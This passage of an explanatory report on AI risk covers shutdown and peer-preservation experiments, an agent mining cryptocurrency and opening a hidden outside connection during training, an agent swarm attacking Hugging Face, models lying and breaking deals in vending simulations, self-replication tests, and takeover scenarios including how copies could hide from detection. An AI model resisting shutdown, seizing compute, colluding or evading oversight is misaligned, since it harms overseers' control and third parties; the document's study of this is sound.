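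The agents had no task to protect, so persistence in a task can't be the whole explanation of peer preservation. But an agent with no task may treat whatever stands out as the problem it is supposed to solve, and here that was a partner's impending shutdown. That would explain why giving the agents other work stopped the sabotage. The results also fit a real but weak reluctance to lose a partner, which other work easily displaces. The effect of describing the shutdown as routine fits both explanations, because a routine shutdown is less dramatic and may also seem less permanent.

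Thilo Hagendorff, who led the Stuttgart work, says in Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff* that alignment is "extremely successful", but he excludes multi-agent systems that set and pursue their own goals from that assessment. The improvement on Anthropic's blackmail test therefore may not carry over to large groups of agents, which companies increasingly use.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

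The clearest report of an AI system acquiring resources without being asked comes from *Let It Flow (2025)*, by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. ROME practised in *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of it was trying to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

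The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent's own actions had led to the traffic. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and had once opened a hidden connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

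The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. They fit the definition of resource acquisition, since the agent used compute for a purpose nobody had approved. It is less clear that they were instrumental, because the team doesn't identify any further goal that the mining served. It also doesn't report any use of money earned or say how many episodes there were. ROME's training material included terminal sessions from programmers' forums, so the agent may have been trying out commands it had learned, without any plan to make money.

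The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes further than the team's account. A hidden connection could have weakened the company's control over the server, but the team doesn't say the agent moved itself elsewhere. The team responded by training ROME on examples of agents choosing safe actions in tasks with hidden security traps.

### Agents on the open internet

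The UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents that it had deliberately given internet access. Scientific American reports that the institute tested seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The agents didn't escape from their sandboxes, and the institute found no evidence that they had harmed anyone.

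An account that outlasts the agent that made it could help a system trying to gather resources, but it could also be left over from an ordinary task. If agents went back to these accounts and used them for something other than the original task, that would be stronger evidence of resource seeking.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger and lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages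 and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers. This suggests persistence in the task more than a wish to survive or gain power, and it fits Palisade's suspicion about training. If developers reward agents for their scores, agents may learn to investigate how those scores are produced. *Peer preservation in LLMs* notes that some of the agents also took unauthorised actions to help their peers. That could be peer preservation, but agents cooperating to work out the scoring would also help one another.

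The attack weakens the objection that such behaviour appears only in artificial settings, because the agents broke into a real company during a test. It also shows that an agent can be dangerous without valuing its own survival. These agents acquired access and a means of communication that OpenAI had never granted them, apparently to learn about a score.

### Telling the motives apart

Survival for a task's sake has the most support. Resistance to shutdown rises when a prompt stresses the goal and mostly falls when the prompt makes clear that shutdown comes first. The evidence for survival for its own sake is thin. It is mainly that models resisted more when shutdown was permanent, and Gemini 3 Pro resisted only 1% of the time when it had no peer, which is evidence against it. The ROME and Hugging Face cases both involve resource seeking, but only the Hugging Face agents had an apparent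 reason for it. Peer preservation fits none of the three descriptions well, because the agent protects another AI.

An experiment could separate these motives by varying the task and the shutdown independently. Suppose the maths agent gets the same polite instruction to comply in four situations:

| Situation | Agent that values only the task | Agent that values its own running |
|---|---|---|
| Problems remain, and nobody else will solve them | May resist | May resist |
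| Problems remain, and an identical copy will solve them | Complies | May resist |
| All problems solved, shutdown is permanent | Complies | May resist |
| All problems solved, shutdown lasts one night | Complies | Has little reason to resist |

The researchers could then repeat all four situations in dramatic language. If resistance depended much more on the language than on the situation, role-play would be the better explanation. The Google DeepMind prompt about a more capable replacement comes close to the second situation, and the models complied. The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers removed the task but studied a partner's shutdown. None of these experiments quite covers the third situation, in which an agent has finished its work and faces its own permanent shutdown.

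The prompt would also have to specify what would end. *How to Count AIs (2026)* points out that "the agent" in a shutdown test could be the model, one running instance of it or a single conversation. An agent that identified with the model's weights would lose nothing when a conversation ended, so its compliance would reveal little about whether it valued survival. Researchers could run separate versions of the test in which the operators close the conversation, stop the running instance or delete the weights.

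Researchers could measure the strength of a motive by testing what an agent would give up to satisfy it. Once the agent had solved its 100 problems, they could offer it another hour of running time, with nothing to do, in exchange for deleting five of its solutions. An agent that cared only about the problems would refuse. They could test resource seeking in the same way, by offering extra compute that couldn't help with the task. If the agent gave up solutions for this compute, persistence in the task wouldn't explain its behaviour, though a habit from training still might.

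## Could AI systems obtain and hold resources of their own?

An agent that wanted compute or money would have to get it from somebody and then stop that person from taking it back. People might grant it resources, which is how AI systems get nearly everything they use today. It might also earn them by selling its work, or take them through fraud, hacking or force.

| Route | What it could supply | What would stand in the way |
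|---|---|---|
| Grant | Compute and energy in bulk, and sometimes money, robots or staff to direct | Little at first, but the owner can withdraw it |
| Earning | Money, which can buy human labour and rented compute | Identity checks, competitors, and laws that don't let an AI own anything |
| Taking | Mainly compute and money | Security teams and police, and the difficulty of running a power station or factory without its crew |

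The grants are already very large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Using such a grant as its owner intended isn't the kind of resource acquisition that worries people. It would become that kind if the system used the chips for something else, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency, or if the owner could no longer switch the system off.

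An AI system is legally its developer's property, so a person or company would have to hold any money it earned. An agent could most easily take, without permission, resources it can reach over the internet, such as a server on another continent.

### Copying itself and staying online

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills an AI would need to spread copies of itself. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company's systems, installing copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running. The five leading models tested in the first round could rent servers from cloud providers and get weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible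 threat of self-replication.

The tests ran in closed environments, with imitation payment processors and cloud providers where possible, and each covered one part of the process. UK AISI therefore treats failure as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passed every task could. If a model succeeds 80% of the time in each of the four areas, and the chances are independent, it gets through all four in one attempt about 41% of the time. If it could make five attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 93%. The danger depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts somebody, which a test of separate tasks can't measure.

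UK AISI's later results, from the third quarter of 2025, showed that several of these abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the increases as fast. Models also got better at working alone in general. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that they could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested, so these results probably understate what current models could do on the same tasks. The results are weaker evidence about real banks and cloud companies, which can change their checks once they notice abuse.

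### Running a business and paying people

An AI that could earn a steady income might not need to steal. Andon Labs tests whether models can earn money by having them run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. Some of the suppliers are dishonest. The score is an average over five runs.

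In mid-2026, Andon Labs had three AI models run competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls the same sum a profit and reports that the model lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its rivals.

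That is a reasonable result for a year of running a vending machine, but it would buy little compute. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $11,182 pays for one chip for less than eight months. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 3.6 million times as much as the vending machine's $11,182.

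Real shops have been harder for AI systems to run than simulated ones. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes a trial with Anthropic in which an AI shopkeeper could find suppliers and set prices, but lost money in the first phase through mistakes and discounts that customers exploited. Business improved in the second phase, but the companies had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much the newer model helped.

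The same work includes a small example of AI agents paying for human labour. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Agents made all the business decisions, and when a machine needed restocking they could ask Andon Labs, which might do it for a fee. So an agent can recognise that a job needs a person and pay for one. But Andon Labs had set up the arrangement, knew its customer was an AI and could end the business at any time. The case doesn't show that an agent could recruit strangers, or keep them working once its owner objected.

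AI systems already earn far more than this for their developers. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The companies decide how to spend this money. An AI inside such a company would gain more from influence over the budget than from any business it could run in secret.

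### How many copies the chips could run

Training a large model takes much more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky used this to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people, if enough copies worked together.

He assumed that around 2036 somebody would build an AI able to do anything a person could do from a computer. Training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could instead provide:

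10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million years of work

That is roughly 300 million copies running for a year, which Karnofsky compares with 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

Figures for one real company give a smaller number. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025. This is Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.
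- An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.
- Chips that run models achieve between 5% and 30% of that, a range from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025.
- Each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed.
- OpenAI stops training models and serving customers, and uses every chip to run copies.

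At full speed, the chips would run about 34 million copies. At 5–30% of full speed, they would run between 1.7 and 10 million. A copy running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone on a 40-hour week, so these copies would work as many hours as about 7 to 43 million full-time workers.

Karnofsky's figure is so much larger because he imagined far more chips. At 30% of full speed, OpenAI's chips would take about 30 years to perform 10³⁰ operations.

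The least certain assumption is how much computation equals one worker. Epoch AI tried several answers for OpenAI's chips in 2025. If a worker needs as much computation as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips running OpenAI's models could do the work of only about 100,000 people. Another method compares *tokens* (words or pieces of words). GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion a day, and a person thinks through about 240,000 in a working day, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often used many more tokens than a person would for the same software task, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do.

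Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. They base chip production on projected shipments of the specialised memory the chips need. An agent can run all week, about 4.2 times a full-time worker's hours, so this equals about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is about 1.9 billion. These totals are worldwide and leave out delays in building data centres. One company with 10–15% of the chips, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, could run between 3 and 25 million of the best agents.

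The number of AI agents could rise faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once human-level AI exists. Given the world figures above, the amount of hardware this would require is no longer implausible.

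Hours of work don't measure ability, though. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Models that do best when they reason for longer would also use more compute per task, so fewer of them could run at once.

A company also would not give every chip to copies of its AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and that a copy with no better ideas than the human staff would not be worth the chips it used. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* allows for this in its scenario, where the leading company gives only 6% of its compute to the copies. That is still enough to run about a million of them, thinking at 50 times human speed.

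### When a lead becomes decisive

A large population of copies would matter most if nobody else had one. An actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the rest, from abilities that no rival has. Karnofsky thinks the advantage could also come from numbers and resources alone.

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving:

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

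In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips to double roughly every nine months. If an actor's compute grew at that rate, a two-month lead would give it only about 17% more than its pursuer. If AI research accelerated so much that some ability doubled every half-month, the same lead would make the actor 16 times better at it.

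The leader in AI would still need time to turn better abilities into power over others. If it needed a year to build weapons or factories, a rival two months behind would have the same abilities for ten of those months. The leader would have to act within its two-month lead or stop the rival from catching up. It would also have to survive the response, and a country with nuclear weapons might be able to deter an attack even if it were hopelessly behind in AI. A decisive advantage therefore seems more plausible if the leader can use existing computers and weapons than if it has to build a new industry first.

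An AI that escaped with a few rented servers would start far behind the leading AI companies. Second Thoughts' 2026 commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. The escaped AI could keep running but probably couldn't train a successor to match those companies' models. It would also have to grow quickly to keep its share of the world's AI compute. That total roughly tripled in 2025, so an AI that doubled its compute that year would have lost about a third of its share.

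### One AI, many AIs or a few people

Millions of copies of one AI inside a single company might act together, as Salib and Goldstein suppose, but most of the world's compute would be outside their reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. To make up for this, the copies would need to be much more capable than the AI systems on the other chips, or to persuade those systems to join them.

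Karnofsky argues that a balance between companies won't protect people if the companies' AI systems have goals unlike ours and are willing to join forces. He therefore compares the combined resources of all AIs with those of all humans. His argument depends on whether the AIs would cooperate, and many people hope that rival systems would keep one another in check instead.

The vending contest offers a little evidence that AI systems might not cooperate. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 signed agreements while secretly lowering its prices. But cheating on a price agreement brings in money at once, whereas AI systems planning a takeover might all lose if one stopped cooperating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, though they all came from one company. AI systems with different goals seem more likely to strike limited bargains than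 to act as a single group, and those bargains could still exclude people.

A small group of people with obedient AI would face fewer obstacles at the start than a misaligned system would. The heads of an AI company can already sign leases, hold bank accounts and decide how the company uses its chips, and they could do all of this openly. With AI staff, they would also depend less on people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect that safeguard to weaken. Governments, courts, shareholders and rival companies could still stop the group, and it would fail if its AI were less obedient than it believed. But this route needs no change in the law and no AI with goals of its own, so it is the easiest of the three to imagine with the resources people hold today.

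### Chips in a few places

AI chips are concentrated in a small number of very large buildings, which makes them more rewarding to seize. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That would be around 3% of the world's total if about 16 million were working worldwide. Control may also pass to fewer companies. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last without an economic transformation.

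Large sites are also easy to find and switch off. Karnofsky accepts that if AI systems openly turned on people, humans could attack or shut down the few areas with most of the servers. In his scenario, the AIs would therefore first need a base safe from shutdown, perhaps on property owned by human allies. He suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a fairly small space, possibly underground.

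A large population of AI copies would be difficult to hide on present hardware. On the earlier assumptions, a million copies would need between 170,000 and a million H100s. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each, so the site would draw between 180 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, as much as 145,000 to 870,000 American homes, and the electricity supplier would know about it. A thousand copies would be much easier to hide, because they would need only a thousandth as much power, which would look normal for a small data centre. Even a large population could be hidden if the copies stayed on their developer's own machines and only appeared to be doing its work. Electricity use would not reveal them, so the company would have to check what its chips were computing.

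The shortage of chips also gives people some protection from an escaped AI. Karnofsky worries about a world with plenty of compute but few AI systems running, because a single escaped AI could rent the spare compute and run many copies of itself. In 2026 companies were competing for chips, so an escaped AI would have had to outbid them. Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen by about 30% by May.

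The companies with the most capable models mostly don't own their machines, either. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic rents a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor. If an AI gained control of OpenAI or Anthropic, the owners of the machines could still cut it off.

Governments have authority over most of these data-centre owners. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the United States as dominating the data-centre buildout, with almost three-quarters of the world total in May 2025. China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The US government could therefore interrupt most of the world's AI by acting at home, though it would need other governments' help to stop the rest.

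It is less certain that the government would do so in time. America's biggest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, around 2% of the country's GDP, and OpenAI alone serves about a billion users. Switching everything off would be very costly, so officials would probably want strong evidence first, and an AI that behaved well until it was ready would give them little. The cost would also rise as companies and public services came to rely on AI, so switching it off would be easiest while the threat still looked small.

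A government able to switch off the chips could also take them for itself. It already has an army, a tax system and legal authority over the owners, so it could become the small human group with obedient AI. If the chips were spread among more countries, each government would gain less by seizing those within its reach, but a misaligned AI would have more places to operate, and more governments would have to agree to shut it down.

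## How fast could AI capability rise?

The faster AI improves, the more a lead is worth and the less time people have to respond. Progress might speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Because good ideas usually get harder to find, an explosion would follow only if each improvement in AI added more to research than the next one required.

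### A simple model of the feedback

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops that also involve better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop could run fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction. That paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

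"Software" here means the algorithms, data and code that determine how much AI a given set of chips can provide. If the software level doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let R be all the research done so far and S the software level:

S = Rʳ, and the pace of research is proportional to S

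The exponent *r* measures how productive research is. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, defines it as the number of times software doubles when accumulated research doubles.

To double S, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI is now doing research twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the model gives:

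| r | Second doubling | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12.3 years | 82 years |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, even with AI doing all the research. At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into the first 4.6 years, which can't happen. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. A model like this can still describe a long stretch of growth before some limit applies.

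Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data in three subfields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would advance ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. The timing depends heavily on *r*. If the first doubling takes six months, the simple model reaches a tenfold pace in 1.6 years when *r* is 1.9 and in 4.1 years when it is 1.2.

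The historical estimates may also be a poor guide to how fast software would improve without new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms have so far arrived alongside rapidly growing compute. Some of those algorithms help much more in very large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips might gain less from better algorithms.

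### Chips for experiments and time for training

AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, which the simple model leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls the need for heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. Beyond some point, extra AI researchers might just wait for chips to run their experiments.

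Suppose a developer gets 100 times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. If every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, research goes no faster. If cleverer researchers can partly make up for the shortage by choosing better experiments, the pace of research might grow with the square root of their number, making it ten times faster. Doubling the workforce would then raise the pace by only 41%, so *r* would have to be above 2 for progress in the model to accelerate, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

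Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether the need for large experiments would prevent a software explosion. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this, but small experiments can be misleading about what works at full size. Chan and colleagues argue that research labour must matter a lot, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That seems right, but having ten times as many researchers could speed up progress far less than losing nine tenths of them would slow it.

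A large training run can also take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Progress could still be fast with a minimum generation time. If each generation took three months and squared the previous software level, a starting level of 2 would rise to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. Developers might also avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run.

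Another limit is that AI may speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly, producing "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve whatever is holding progress back. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its own speed.

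### How large a software explosion could be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine estimates of four things: how much faster software would improve when AI first automated the research, the value of *r*, how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

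The Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate a much larger gain. He suggests that a million-fold improvement in software might turn 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The amount of thinking they do would rise from the equivalent of 900,000 people to the equivalent of 3.6 billion, and each system would also be more capable.

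Davidson and Houlden describe the model as "extremely basic" and put little faith in its specific numbers. The estimated limits of software are particularly uncertain because they rest on interviewees' guesses about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply on the LessWrong version, one of them accepts that the paper should have used a much wider range and given more weight to dramatic explosions. A severe shortage of chips for experiments would make such explosions less likely.

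Ord adds that most models of this kind describe AI labour becoming cheaper, not AI becoming more intelligent. He thinks they may therefore give something like a lower bound, since a developer could pursue greater intelligence whenever that was more worthwhile than running more copies. The two options are hard to compare because nobody has a good measure of intelligence that extends far beyond the human level.

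### What AI contributes to AI research now

AI systems are doing a rapidly growing share of the research at the companies that build them. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work.

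AI's share of the work could rise a long way before progress speeds up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only 35% faster. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. This calculation is simplified, because AI also helps with work that people still lead. But it explains how AI's share could grow 26-fold in five months while progress, as Chan and colleagues describe it, stayed rapid but largely steady.

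METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It also shows the horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced recent values by up to 20%.

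By May 2026, METR estimated that the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. From 16 hours, six doublings would bring the horizon to about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. That would take about a year and a half at the faster rate and a little over three years at the slower one. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. These extrapolations depend on a trend that METR can no longer measure closely. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so somebody would still have to check its work.

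AI models are better at some research tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but do badly at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues say GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

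OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, since companies rarely use scarce chips for something they think useless. But the growth alone doesn't show how valuable they are, because OpenAI didn't report the starting share.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

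Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without any growth in chips or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must be above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

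They set the return to research, the *r* of the simple model, at about 1. They estimate the last number at 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. Progress would therefore accelerate if each point raised research effort by more than about 15%. This is equivalent to the simple model's threshold, because a gain of 4.5 points at 15% per point would roughly double research effort.

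Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, and even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration.

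That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would just exceed it. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made staff only 30% more productive and the next eight brought the total to fourfold, each of the later points would have added about 15%. But the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate of how much AI helps them, and their work is only part of what research needs, so total research effort must have grown by less.

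Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They think it would more likely begin with narrow abilities, in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then improve very fast at making algorithms more efficient but slowly at running a business or a biology laboratory. A narrow system could also discover a way for AI to learn much faster from experience, which would spread the gains to other kinds of work.

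Forecasts differ about how fast AI capability could rise and what would count as fast. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of *effective compute* (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible because an AI could build its successor alone and still make progress no faster than a human team if ideas were becoming harder to find or chips were scarce.

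Participants also disagreed at a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration in progress, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The 2026 figures make the second view harder to defend for programming, but they don't show whether progress will accelerate.

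Even if an acceleration is technically possible, people could slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter most if progress still depended on more chips. A software explosion could happen on existing chips, so to slow it, a government would have to restrict what companies did in their existing data centres.

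### What people lose when progress speeds up

People usually find out what is wrong with a technology by using it. Ord warns that faster progress would mean larger jumps in capability between released models, leaving society no chance to learn from intermediate systems. A misaligned intermediate system might try to evade shutdown and fail, revealing its goals while it was too weak to do much harm. Without such systems, the first serious attempt could come from a far more capable one and succeed.

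OpenAI and METR published their findings on the Hugging Face attack a little over six weeks after it ended. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would have advanced as much in that time as it now does in more than a year. The company might have replaced the agents several times by the time the investigators explained how those agents had behaved.

Engineers would also have less time to correct a fault before the faulty system helped design its successors. Ord worries, as do Chan and colleagues, that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt later systems, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. AI could speed up safety research too, so the number of months available isn't all that matters. But people would have to know whether they could trust the AI doing this research, and Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

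Faster AI progress would make it harder for rivals to catch up. At ten times today's pace, a company two months behind would be missing progress that now takes 20 months. A lead of that size could become a decisive strategic advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that even the prospect of such an advantage might lead a rival state to threaten or attack first.

Institutions adapt at very different speeds, so a faster rise would open gaps between threats and defences. Chan and colleagues compare computer security with biology. AI might find and repair software weaknesses as quickly as another AI could exploit them. It could also design a vaccine as quickly as someone else designed a virus, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the same change in the labour market to hurt workers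 more if it happens faster, because fewer of them can retrain or retire in time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that compressing decades of research into years or months could also bring great medical advances and better tools for cooperation. A government with such tools might decide faster, but it would still need elections, court hearings and public consultations, which lose part of their purpose if shortened. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments should prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, for instance by agreeing on limits to how fast AI capability can grow and on ways to check that companies comply.

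### Losing control without an explosion

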